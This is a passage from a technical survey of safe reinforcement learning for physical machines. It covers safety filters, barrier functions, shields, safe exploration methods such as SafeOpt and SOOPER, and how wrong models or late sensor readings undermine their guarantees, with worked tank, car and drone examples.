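| Reachability | Equations, disturbance bound | Look up $V$ and its slope | Grid grows exponentially | Disturbance bound too wide |
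| Predictive filter | Model, error bound, terminal set | Plan $N$ steps | Planning takes longer | Short plans, tightened limits |
| Grid shield | Simulator | Look up a cell | Grid grows exponentially | Coarse cells |

In their tutorial, Wang and colleagues recommend reachability for systems with few variables and known equations, because it comes closest to finding the largest safe set. Barrier functions need almost no computation to run if the equations have a suitable structure, though limits on the motors complicate their design. For systems with many variables, Wang and colleagues recommend learned certificates.

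In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) measured how much caution can reduce performance. Their own filter starts from a small region that engineers can prove safe with standard tools. A neural network, trained beforehand on the model, serves as a backup policy that steers the machine back to this region. At each step, the filter simulates the backup policy and permits only inputs from which that policy can still return the machine to the region.

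In one simulated task, a drone with ten state variables had to follow a vertical loop whose top lay above a 3-metre ceiling. Both the new filter and a barrier filter kept the drone below the ceiling in all 10,000 test episodes. The typical position error was 0.59 metres with the new filter and 3.71 metres with the barrier filter. The barrier filter could correct only the thrust because its barrier condition left out rotation, which affects height less directly. CPO and a Lagrangian method, which both limit expected cost, exceeded the ceiling in 30% and 41% of episodes, respectively.

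The new filter takes under a millisecond per decision on a graphics processor, but its proof requires an exact model. The other filters also depend on their models. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Stochastic Explorer* that this dependence makes reachability and barrier methods hard to adapt when a robot encounters unknown surroundings.

### Learning with and without the filter

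A filter added after training can't prevent accidents during training, and it also tends to give worse results. In a task by Brorholt and colleagues, a car had to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. The agent trained with a shield had an average cost of 6,912, while the agent that got the shield only after training had a cost of 11,371. The second agent's shield picked at random among the safe actions when it intervened, but letting it pick the lowest-cost one reduced the cost only to 10,768. Agents that train without a shield learn strategies that rely on unsafe moves, and these strategies work badly once the shield blocks those moves.

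Yun and colleagues found the same on the drone task, where adding the filter only after training made tracking 41–45% worse. When they removed the filter from a drone that had trained with it, none of the test episodes was safe.

In the pendulum experiment of Cheng and colleagues, the filter at first had to hold the pendulum at the edge of the safe region, but by the end of training it no longer intervened. This result probably differs from the drone's because of the tasks. An upright pendulum is far from its limits, whereas the drone's loop would take it through the ceiling, so a learner that relies on the filter never has to learn to stop the drone in time.

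How the learner uses corrections may also matter, as it does with post-shields. Cheng and colleagues train a second network to reproduce all earlier corrections and add its output to the policy, so the next update starts from what the machine actually did.

### When the barrier is a neural network

One line of algebra gives the barrier for the braking car, but it may be impossible to write one down for a walking robot. Guerrier and colleagues add that engineers usually don't know the size of the largest safe set. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, point out that barrier functions suit machine learning because a learnable function can express them. Training typically penalises the network wherever it gives an unsafe state a positive margin, and wherever no available control satisfies the barrier condition. *Reachability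 Barrier Networks* (2025) instead trains networks to approximate the Hamilton–Jacobi solution and uses the result as a barrier.

Using a network as the barrier gives up the proof of safety, because training tests the network only at sampled states, whereas the algebra for the car covers every state. A barrier that is right at 99.9% of states can still have a gap at the edge of the safe set, and the filter will let the machine through it. A low average error does little to ensure safety, because a learner may spend much of its early training at the edge, as the pendulum did.

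Engineers can restore the proof by checking the network after training, for example on a grid of points. Suppose each variable runs from 0 to 1, the barrier condition holds with 0.05 to spare at every grid point, and its value changes by at most 10 per unit of distance. The condition then holds everywhere within 0.005 of a grid point, so points 0.01 apart cover the whole space. That takes about 10 billion points for five variables and $10^{20}$ for ten, the same growth that made the finite game impractical.

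Bound propagation often takes less computation. A program takes a box of states and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that the network and its slope can have anywhere in the box. If the worst combination of these values satisfies the barrier condition, the whole box passes; otherwise, the program splits the box and checks each part. Large boxes far from the edge pass quickly, so most of the computation goes into the difficult regions. Because the calculated ranges are wider than the true ones, verifying a correct barrier may take many splits, and more with larger networks or additional variables. If the program finds a real violation, engineers can retrain the network on it or recompute the barrier in that region with exact reachability.

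Testing random episodes is cheaper than either method, but the result holds only for the policy and starting states in the test.

The filter of Yun and colleagues simulates the backup policy from the machine's current state and checks whether that route stays safe and reaches the proven region, so it doesn't need to verify the policy's network. If the network steers badly from some state, the route fails the check and the filter doesn't count that state as safe. A poor network therefore makes the filter more cautious but not less safe, provided that the simulation's model is right. In a simulated lane-keeping task, the policy could return to the proven region from 98% of the largest safe set, measured at one speed.

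## Exploring outward from a policy known to be safe

Safety filters need equations of motion and a bound on their error before learning starts. Engineers who lack good equations may still have a policy they trust, such as an old controller that performs badly but keeps the machine safe. An agent can start from this policy, change its behaviour slightly, and use the resulting measurements to judge how much more it can safely change.

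### A way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) compares exploring outward from a safe policy to learning to fly a model helicopter. A beginner lifts the helicopter just off the ground, puts it back down, and flies higher only after some practice. Until then, the helicopter stays low enough to land safely by switching it off.

The corresponding requirement for an agent is *returnability*. Suppose the operator may call the agent back at any time, and let $s_T$ be the state it is in when that happens. An exploration policy is acceptable if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ with

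$$\Pr\big(\pi_r \text{ leads from } s_T \text{ back to the start}\big) \ge p,$$

where the operator chooses $p$. The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about which model is right.

The agent needs a single return policy that works across the models it considers possible, rather than a different way back in each. Suppose a robot can enter a valley with two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and it doesn't know which is which. There is a way home in either case, but the robot has only a 50% chance of picking it.

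Averaging the models can also hide a danger. Suppose a gate on the robot's way home either always opens or never does, with equal probability. The robot then has a 50% chance of being trapped forever. But in the average model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get through eventually.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether an acceptable policy exists is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. Their algorithm uses the average model but subtracts a penalty at each step for uncertainty about the transition probabilities. This gives a provable lower bound on the probability of returning. The algorithm first computes the best return policy, then the most informative exploration policy that keeps this bound above $p$. It handled grid worlds of up to 50 by 100 cells and explored better than standard methods, which tended to get stuck.

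The agent also has to learn about an action before taking it. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let its beliefs about different places depend on each other, so that it can use a measurement in one place to update its beliefs about the next.

### How a safe region grows

Suppose engineers want to know how long the tank's inflow valve can stay open in a fixed filling routine. The flows are the same in every run, but nobody has measured them. The engineers do know that the level can't rise by more than 2 litres a second. They start with an opening time they know is safe, and the water stops 1.0 litre below a safety mark.

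Each extra second can use up at most 2 litres of this margin, so the valve can stay open for another $1.0/2 = 0.5$ seconds. The agent tries this and measures a margin of 0.6 litres. That certifies a further $0.6/2 = 0.3$ seconds, and the safe region now extends to 0.8 seconds beyond the original setting. In general, a margin $m(x)$ measured at setting $x$ certifies every setting $x'$ with

$$m(x) - L\,|x' - x| \ge 0,$$

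where $L$ is the largest possible slope, here 2 litres per second. A function whose slope never exceeds such a limit is *Lipschitz continuous*, and $L$ is its Lipschitz constant.

Between the two runs, the margin shrank by only 0.8 litres per extra second. If that rate holds, the limit of the safe region moves to 0.98 seconds, then to 1.09, and approaches but never passes 1.25, where the margin is zero.

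The safe region also can't expand past unsafe settings to reach safe ones beyond them. Some motors vibrate dangerously at medium speeds but run smoothly at higher ones. An agent that starts at low speeds and expands the region this way will never reach the high speeds, however good they are, because it can't certify the medium speeds as safe.

### Gaussian processes and confidence sets

Real measurements contain noise, and most machines have more than one setting. Many methods therefore estimate the unknown function with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. A *kernel* $k(x,x')$ specifies how strongly the values at two inputs are related, and this relation usually weakens as the inputs get further apart. After $t$ measurements, the process gives a mean estimate $\mu_t(x)$ and a standard deviation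 $\sigma_t(x)$ for every input. The standard deviation is small near the measurements and grows away from them.

A safety proof needs a *confidence set*, which here contains all the functions that stay within $\beta_t$ standard deviations of the mean. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true function $f$ must satisfy

$$|f(x) - \mu_t(x)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x) \quad \text{for all inputs } x \text{ and all times } t.$$

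Two standard deviations aren't enough for this. A common choice that does satisfy the condition is

$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}.$$

Here $R$ describes the noise, and $\gamma_{t-1}$ is the most information that $t-1$ measurements could provide. $B$ is an upper limit on the function's *RKHS norm*, a measure of how large and wiggly the function is relative to the kernel. Someone has to supply $B$ before learning starts.

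The filling routine shows how much depends on $\beta$. Suppose the kernel is $\exp(-(x-x')^2/2)$ and the only measurement is an exact margin of 1.0 at $x = 0$. The mean at distance $x$ is then $k = \exp(-x^2/2)$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-k^2}$. The lower edge of the confidence set stays above zero up to a distance of $\sqrt{\ln(1+1/\beta^2)}$:

| $\beta$ | Extra opening time certified (seconds) |
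|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

If the correct value is 10 and the engineers use 2, the agent treats a region almost five times too wide as safe.

### SafeOpt and its successors

Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in 2015 for tuning settings, such as those of a controller, under a safety limit. It starts from a few settings known to be safe and uses a Gaussian process and a known Lipschitz constant to infer which others are safe. Among all the safe settings, it identifies those that might be the best and those whose measurement might enlarge the safe region, then tests the one with the widest confidence interval. With high probability, it never tests an unsafe setting and converges to the best one it can reach safely. Researchers have used SafeOpt and its variants to tune robot controllers and deep brain stimulation.

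SafeOpt can try any certified setting at any time, but a moving machine has to reach a state before it can measure anything there. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) therefore add two conditions to the requirement that measurements certify a new state as safe. The agent must be able to reach the state from the current safe region and return to that region through other certified states. In the tank example, a rule based only on the water level would accept 97 litres with a valve that opened a second ago, but the return condition rejects this dangerous state.

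In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017) move to continuous states and unknown dynamics. They use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity from control theory, to find a region from which the current policy provably brings the machine back to its resting point. Data from inside this region improve the model of the dynamics, and a better model lets them certify a larger region. The theory requires someone to reset the machine by hand at every time step. The algorithm also checks the region on a grid, so it suits only machines with few state variables.

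Gaussian processes are also slow, because with standard methods the computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. The agent moves on a finite map and knows where each move leads, but not which places are safe. It stores a few running sums for each place and, after a measurement, updates only those for places within a distance $\lambda$, so the time per update stays constant as data accumulate.

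The agent certifies new places as safe by applying the slope rule from the filling routine to the lower end of each confidence interval. It must also be able to reach each place and return. Murali and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never enters an unsafe place, and that it finds a near-optimal policy in finite time. These guarantees require a safe starting area and a known Lipschitz constant, but no value for $B$. In tests on artificial grids and real terrain data from Mars, the agent found nearly three times as many safe places as a method based on Gaussian processes, in a fraction of the time and with no safety violations.

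The averaging leaves an error of up to $L\lambda$ that more data can't remove. With a slope limit of $L = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the interval always extends at least 0.2 to either side of the estimate, so the agent usually won't explore places where the margin is smaller than 0.2. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces this error but leaves fewer measurements to average.

### Where the growth stops

A better model can be used to certify a larger safe region, which provides data to improve the model further. Yang and colleagues study where this process ends. For each state and action, their model gives a set of possible next states that must contain the true one. A *feasible zone* is a collection of state-action pairs from which the agent can stay safe forever, whichever of the possible next states occurs.

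Yang and colleagues' algorithm computes the largest feasible zone under the current model. It then uses data from inside that zone, together with a Lipschitz constant, to rule out as many possible next states as it can, both inside and outside the zone. It repeats these steps until neither the zone nor the model changes. They prove that the zone never shrinks and that the process converges to this equilibrium. At that point, no measurement the agent can safely take would enlarge the zone.

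They also prove that some continuity assumption is necessary. Without one, the zone could never grow larger than the initial model allows, the same obstacle as with the boost button on the two tanks.

Ruling out every next state that the data contradict is NP-hard, so the practical algorithm removes only those that a quicker test can eliminate. The resulting zone is still safe but may be smaller than the data would justify. On classic control tasks, the algorithm had no violations and reached equilibrium within a few rounds. The theory covers only deterministic systems.

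### Handing over to the safe policy

Mapping every safe state becomes impractical for robots with many state variables. Recent methods instead check whether a policy would keep the expected cost within a budget, as in a constrained MDP. In *ActSafe*, As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) present an agent that plans optimistically about the unknown dynamics, which draws it to places where it has much to learn, but pessimistically about the safety constraint. They prove that, under smoothness assumptions, the agent stays safe while learning and finds a near-optimal policy in finite time. It ignores reward at first, so its performance in that phase can be arbitrarily poor.

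Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine exploration with the task itself. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a safe baseline policy $\hat\pi$, trained in a simulator or on old data. At each step, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of what will follow if the agent takes its proposed action $a_t$ and the baseline then takes over. The agent may act only if

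$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c(s_\tau,a_\tau) + \gamma^t\, Q_c^{\hat\pi}(s_t,a_t) < d,$$

where $Q_c^{\hat\pi}$ is the forecast and $d$ the budget. Otherwise, the baseline chooses the action.

Suppose the tank has a budget of 25 seconds of overflow per episode and the careful policy as its baseline. (We ignore discounting.) The tank has overflowed for 8 seconds so far, and the forecast for the rest of the episode is 14 seconds, for a total of 22, so the agent may act. Later, the overflow so far is 12 seconds and the forecast is 13. The total has reached the budget, so the careful policy takes over.

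The forecast comes from a learned model. SOOPER makes the forecast pessimistic by adding a cost at every step in proportion to the model's uncertainty. As data accumulate, this added cost shrinks and the baseline policy has to take over less often.

The agent practises in simulated episodes on the same model. Each episode ends where the baseline would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the baseline would earn from that point. It therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can earn more by itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect data even where it expects little reward. The data matters because the best policy may lie outside the set the agent can currently prove safe.

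Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. They also bound the regret by a term of order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ episodes, where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn. This is sublinear only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. The proofs assume:

- random noise with a normal distribution,
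- known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, reward and cost,
- a known limit $B$ on the RKHS norm of the dynamics,
- a baseline that meets the budget in every model the agent initially considers possible, and whose expected cost from any state is no higher than that of the best policy within the budget.

In simulation, Wendl and colleagues trained baselines on slightly wrong versions of five tasks, then continued learning on the correct versions. They estimated reward and cost from 128 runs at a time and repeated each experiment five times. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks, and no other method that did so earned clearly more reward. It also worked on a task where the agent had to swing up a pole using only camera images.

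They then trained on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while making 60 decisions a second. The baseline came from a simple simulator. Over five repetitions, the average cost stayed within the limit, and the final policy earned about twice the baseline's reward. The method also worked in a second test on the car, again with five repetitions, using a baseline trained on roughly ten minutes of recorded driving.

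The baseline helps the agent learn as well as preventing accidents. In a simulated navigation task with a smaller goal than the one the baseline was trained on, agents that learned their own policy from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes. An agent that began with the baseline's policy but braked when in danger stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

### Safety in every sampled model

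SOOPER can be overcautious because it adds extra cost for uncertainty. Vignola and colleagues instead draw complete models of the dynamics at random from a Gaussian process and require the policy to stay within the budget in every one. With enough samples, at least one model is probably close to the real machine, in which case a policy that is safe in all of them by a small margin is also safe on the real machine.

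As data arrive, the algorithm corrects each sampled model so that it stays within the current confidence set. The samples become more alike, and more policies pass the test. A separate constraint ensures exploration by requiring the policy to visit states whose total uncertainty reaches a threshold. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets this requirement, the agent uses it. When no safe policy can meet it, the agent has little left to learn and stops exploring.

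Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy used in training keeps its expected cost within the budget. After a finite number of episodes, the final policy is also nearly as good as the best one that a continuous path of safe policies connects to the starting point. Like the motor, the agent can't jump over an unsafe gap. For a machine with $n$ state variables, the number of samples $M$ must be at least

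$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\big(1 - e^{-n(B^2/2 + \phi)}\big)},$$

where $e^{-\phi}$ is the probability that a random function from the process, centred on zero, stays within the required distance of zero everywhere.

This number can be enormous. With $B = 2$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $e^{-\phi}$ at 5%, a pendulum with two state variables needs about 65,000 samples, and a car with seven needs about $5 \times 10^{15}$. Even these counts are optimistic. Suppose the pendulum's episodes last 100 steps, each step costs at most 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The theorem's safety margin then stays below 5 only if one sample is within about 0.00004 of the truth everywhere, and the chance of that is far below 5%.

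Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their experiments with Gaussian processes. On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the agent stayed within its cost limit in every episode and came close to the best reward. An agent that checked only the average model exceeded the limit on both tasks. On the pendulum, the new method also learned faster than two versions of ActSafe that only explored during their first three or five episodes.

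They also used the race car. The starting model was trained on 25,000 recorded steps, and the cost limit of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres. Over 75 episodes and three repetitions, the agent improved on the starting policy and stayed within the limit. A version that averaged the models' cost predictions had higher costs during training.

### Returning to a small proven region

A budget on expected cost still allows accidents in single episodes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead limits the probability of any violation. The method requires a simple backup controller and a region in which that controller is known to keep the machine safe forever. Like a predictive safety filter, the shield checks for a route back to this region before each action, but it doesn't require the equations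 of motion because it learns a Gaussian process model during training.

The shield predicts one step under the agent's action and then up to $N$ steps under the backup controller. For each step, it computes an ellipsoid that should contain the machine's state with probability $1-\epsilon_t$. If every ellipsoid lies within the safe limits and the prediction ends in the proven region, the agent may act. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over. Computing the ellipsoids directly from formulas takes much less computation than repeated simulation, which would need about 460,000 runs per decision to show with 99% confidence that a risk is below 1 in 100,000.

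The total risk over an episode is at most the sum of the per-step risks $\epsilon_t$. With 1,000 steps and a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, this guarantees at least a 90% chance of a safe episode. The theorem requires the model's uncertainty estimates to be accurate and the predicted states to be close to normally distributed.

At the end of training, the shielded agent had no violations on any of ten simulated tasks, while CPO, which limits expected cost, still had some on eight. But the shielded agent had violations early in training, before the model's uncertainty estimates were accurate. These early violations are a serious problem for safety during learning. Collecting the first data inside the proven region with the backup controller alone could probably reduce them.

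On the largest task, a one-legged robot with 11 state variables had to hop forward. The shield intervened at every step, leaving the agent no room to learn. The robot earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright but none for moving. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this result to the simple backup controller and the small region in which they could prove it safe.

### What the proofs cover and what the robots ran

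The theorems for SOOPER and the sampling method apply to Gaussian processes with known constants. On the race car, both methods instead used an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks trained on the same task, and treated disagreement between the networks as a measure of uncertainty. Ensembles can handle more data and more variables than Gaussian processes, but the networks are not guaranteed to disagree where they are wrong, because they can all make the same mistake in regions without training data.

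| Method | Covered by the proof | Used in tests |
|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | Gaussian process, uncertainty penalty computed from known constants | Neural ensemble, penalty set by hand |
| Sampling method, simulated pendulum and cart | Enough complete models drawn from a Gaussian process | 30 samples, each step drawn separately |
| Sampling method, race car | As above | 5 neural networks |

Vignola and colleagues state that the version with neural networks "does not inherit the GP theorems". The proof doesn't cover their main tests with Gaussian processes either, because these draw each simulated step separately for speed. The variant closest to the proof also had no violations in their comparison, though it too used only 30 samples.

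The constants in SOOPER's proof would probably prevent it from learning anything on a real machine. The theorem multiplies the model's uncertainty by

$$\lambda = \bar{C}\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{n})\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the larger of the highest cost per step and the kernel's maximum, $n$ is the number of state variables and $\sigma$ is the noise. With $\bar{C} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $n = 7$, $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, this is about 7,200. Suppose the model's uncertainty is only 0.001 everywhere, a hundredth of the noise. The forecast then rises by about 720, although the true discounted cost can never exceed 100. The baseline would always be in control.

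The tests are therefore evidence for the practical algorithms, and the theorems mainly explain why the design is sensible. The evidence is encouraging but limited, since all three hardware tests, two of SOOPER and one of the sampling method, used the same kind of small car and obstacles. The tests included 13 training runs in total, and the researchers reported costs averaged over each test's runs. Both methods also rely on resetting the machine after each episode.

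### A constant that nobody knows

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, raise a more basic objection. Even with a true Gaussian process, the guarantee depends on $B$, which they argue engineers can hardly ever derive from what they know about a machine. For example, an engineer who knows how fast a tank fills still can't say what the RKHS norm of its filling curve is. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants has used a rule of thumb for $\beta$, which removes the safety guarantee. SOOPER and the sampling method have the same difficulty, since their proofs also need $B$.

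Part of the problem is that the standard formula for $\beta$ is too cautious, which tempts people to replace it. Fiedler and colleagues' version of SafeOpt, Real-β-SafeOpt, computes a tighter $\beta$ from the measurements collected so far. This preserves the proof, but the algorithm still needs $B$.

Their main remedy, LoSBO, removes $B$ from the safety check and certifies settings using only a known Lipschitz constant and a known limit on the measurement error. If the tank's gauge is accurate to 0.1 litres, a reading of 1.0 means a margin of at least 0.9, so LoSBO certifies another 0.45 seconds of opening time. It uses the Gaussian process only to help choose which certified setting to try next, so a bad value of $\beta$ can slow the search but can't make it unsafe. In tests on artificial functions, LoSBO was safe and found better settings than existing methods on several kinds of function.

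Engineers still have to know the Lipschitz constant. A follow-up paper, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), argues that control engineers commonly assume they know it, and that it can come from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation. For the tank, it follows directly from the limit on the inflow. A useful constant is harder to find for a walking robot, because its foot changes speed almost instantly when it hits the ground, so any valid constant would be too large to certify much as safe.

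LoSBO also tunes settings rather than planning a sequence of actions, so it can't simply replace SOOPER on the race car. It searches a fixed list of combinations of settings, which becomes too long when there are many settings. Fiedler and colleagues propose another variant, LoS-GP-UCB, for problems with a moderately high number of settings. Murali and colleagues extend the use of a Lipschitz constant to agents that move, but only on a finite map where the agent knows the result of every move.

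## When the prior knowledge is wrong or incomplete

Every safety guarantee described so far depends on assumptions. If one of them is false, the proof no longer applies, and even a small error can cause an accident.

### A stronger pump and a wet road

The tank's shield lets the agent open the valve at up to 93 litres, a limit based on a maximum inflow of 2 litres a second. Suppose the water company raises the pressure and the inflow can now reach 3 litres a second. Opening the valve at 93 litres can then add 9 litres in three seconds and take the level to 102, so the correct limit is now 90.

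An engineer who knows about the new pressure can recompute the shield, but after some other changes no shield exists. Suppose the household adds a second shower, so that 2 litres a second can flow out while as little as 1 flows in. Even with the valve open, a tank holding 99 litres can then run dry in 99 seconds, so no state is winning. The owner needs a wider inlet pipe or a limit on demand.

The braking car has the same weakness. Its filter assumes brakes that manage 8 m/s², so at 20 m/s it allows the car to come within 25 metres of the wall before braking fully. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car hits the wall at

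$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 4 \times 25} \approx 14 \text{ m/s}.$$

A barrier filter with $\alpha = 1$ starts to slow the car at 45 metres, but the car still hits the wall at about 10 m/s if the learner always goes as fast as the filter allows.

The simplest response is a wider margin. A filter that assumes a deceleration of 4 m/s² starts braking at 50 metres, which stops the car in time on the wet road. On ice, where the brakes might achieve only 1 m/s², the car would need 200 metres. Wider margins make the car slower on dry roads, and engineers still have to choose the worst road conditions to allow for.

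A model can fail to match its environment even when that environment is a simulation. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a shield based on equations for a car and verified with the proof-checking program KeYmaera X. In early experiments, the driving simulator diverged from these equations across most of the state space.

### Hazards missing from the specification

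A shield can also enforce the wrong requirement perfectly. Suppose the tank's heating element burns out if the level drops below 20 litres. The specification forbids only an empty tank, so the shield allows the agent to run the level down to 1 litre. The element burns out, but the training record contains no violations. Comparing the model with reality wouldn't reveal the problem, because the water level changes as the model predicts.

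In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) built a shield to protect pedestrians in a driving simulator. A state counts as unsafe if the car moves faster than 2 m/s within 5 metres of a pedestrian who is nearer to the crosswalk than the car is. The specification therefore allows the car to hit a pedestrian at 1.5 m/s. The shield doesn't make the car stop at that speed, though this may be a sensible simplification because the car can stop almost at once.

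In Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), a car with adaptive cruise control must not crash into the car ahead. After 100,000 training steps, the shielded agent avoided a crash from all 12,848 starting states tested. But from 12,375 of them, it braked too often and lost the car ahead. The model leaves out the car behind, which needless braking can endanger on a real road.

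### Wrong, partial and late readings

A shield relies on sensor readings. Suppose the tank's gauge sticks at 60 litres. The shield allows the agent to keep the valve open, and the tank can overflow 20 seconds later. The readings never contradict the abstraction, because it always allows the level to stay the same. Even with the valve open, 1 litre may be flowing in and 1 litre out.

Probabilities would help here. If rises of 0, 1 and 2 litres are equally likely each second, the chance of ten seconds without a rise is 1 in 59,049, so an alarm could go off well before the tank overflows.

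When engineers know in advance what the sensors miss, they can design the shield to account for it. Carr and colleagues built a shield that tracks every state the system might be in, and tested it on six simulated tasks with limited or noisy observations. A learning agent violated the requirement in an average of 3,153 out of 5,000 training episodes without the shield, and in none with it. But if the shield's model lacks a transition that can happen, the true state can drop out of the tracked set, and the shield may then allow actions that are unsafe in that state.

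Readings also arrive late. Suppose the tank's gauge is two seconds behind and the valve has been open for a while. A reading of 97 litres could mean that the level is already 101 and the tank has overflowed. A shield that accounts for the delay must close the valve at a reading of 94 instead of 98, and open it at 3 instead of 1. The highest reading at which the valve may be opened stays at 93, because the level can't have risen while the valve was closed.

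Cano Córdoba and colleagues automate this reasoning. Their shield takes the last observed state and the actions chosen since then, and allows only actions that are safe in every state the system could now be in. It needs a known maximum delay. They tested delays of up to three half-second steps in the driving simulator. The shield braked earlier when delays were longer, and it prevented collisions in every test.

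Their models deliberately overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking power. In the pedestrian tests, rounding in the model still occasionally led the system into states where the shield had no safe action available, but no violation followed.

Delay also reduced performance. In a grid world, a robot collected treasures while avoiding a child who chased it. Over 2,000 steps, its average score fell from 42.5 without delay to 26.8 with a three-step delay, and the shield's interventions rose from 91 to 122.

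### Noticing that the model is wrong

A *run-time model monitor* compares what the system does with what the model predicts. Fulton and Platzer use one in a method they call *justified speculative control*. They first prove that a set of control choices is safe for given equations of motion. From the proof, a program generates two checks:

- The *controller monitor* tests whether an action is one of the proven choices.
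- The *model monitor* tests whether the equations can explain the latest change of state.

While the model monitor's check passes, the agent may take only actions proven safe. If the check fails, the agent may take any action, because the proof no longer gives a reason to prefer some actions over others. The safety theorem covers only environments that always match the model.

Fulton and Platzer tested this on the cruise control task by shifting the distance between the cars by 2 units with 5% probability. Their agent crashed from between 3 and 7 starting states, depending on the length of training, while ordinary Q-learning crashed from over 10,500. But Q-learning did about as badly without the disturbance, so the comparison is weak. A variant rewarded the agent for returning to states that the model describes. With a 50% chance of a shift, the agent then crashed from 34 starting states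 instead of 41.

Lifting all restrictions seems risky on a real machine. A slightly wrong model may still be useful for choosing actions, and when something unexpected happens, braking is usually better than taking an arbitrary action. The fallback that a probabilistic shield uses when no action qualifies could also take over when a monitor fails.

A monitor can also detect an error too late. On the wet road, the car responds normally as long as the barrier filter commands no more than 4 m/s² of braking. When the filter first commands more, the monitor raises the alarm, but the car is then about 30 metres from the wall at 18 m/s and needs 41 metres to stop. If the car had tested hard braking earlier on an empty stretch of road, the same monitor would have found the error in time.

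If the model is inaccurate, a monitor that strictly compares the system's behavior with it may rarely find a match. In the KeYmaera X study, the mismatch between the model and the simulator would have switched the shield off in most of the state space. The researchers therefore dropped most of the model check and tested only whether the car was still in the region from which the proof guarantees safety. This kept the shield on, but the car can stay in that region even when the model's equations are wrong.

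Errors in probabilities take longer to detect. Suppose the chance of a 2-litre rise in the tank increases from 1/3 to 40%. The risk of a flood after opening the valve at 94 litres then increases from 3.7% to 6.4%, which exceeds a 5% limit. By Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence, a monitor needs about 415 observations to distinguish the two rates. If it estimates the rates separately in each state, all of those observations must come from the same state. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) notes that such monitors can be slow to detect small systematic errors, and that a learning agent may visit each state only a few times, if at all.

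### Keeping several models

Engineers who are unsure which model is correct can use several at once. Fulton and Platzer's *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts with a set of models, each with a controller proven safe for it. The agent takes only actions that are safe in every remaining model, and discards a model when an observation contradicts it. As the set shrinks, more actions become available.

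Suppose the car has three models, in which the road allows braking at 8, 4 or 2 m/s². At first it must allow for the weakest braking, so at 20 m/s it must keep 100 metres from the wall. A gentle touch on the brakes gives the same result in all three models. A full brake test that produces 4 m/s² rules out the other two, and the required distance drops to 50 metres. An active version of the algorithm favours such informative actions. If every wrong model can be ruled out by some safe action in every state, the agent eventually identifies the right one.

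The method was tested on cruise control with an unknown factor that changed the effect of the accelerator and brakes from episode to episode. The agent had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 crashes under justified speculative control.

The theorem requires the true model to be in the initial set. If the road allows braking at only 1 m/s², a hard brake test rules out all three models. The published algorithm allows an action if it is safe in every remaining model. With no models left, every action meets this condition, so the car loses its protection. An implementation should treat an empty set as an emergency.

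### Shields that adjust during operation

An adaptive shield can cover a whole range of models instead of a short list. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), experts write a shield that contains unknown quantities and prove it safe for any valid bounds on them. Measurements then narrow the bounds during operation.

In one of their examples, a train must stop before a given point. If the driver commands an acceleration $u$, the train accelerates at $\theta u + \varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown constants. If full braking is $u = -B$, the train can count on a deceleration of

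$$\underline{\theta} B - \bar{\varphi},$$

where $\underline{\theta}$ is a lower bound on $\theta$ and $\bar{\varphi}$ an upper bound on $\varphi$. Suppose $B$ is 1 m/s² and the initial bounds are 0.5 and 0.1. The train can count on 0.4 m/s², so at 20 m/s it must begin braking 500 metres before the stopping point. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05, 235 metres are enough.

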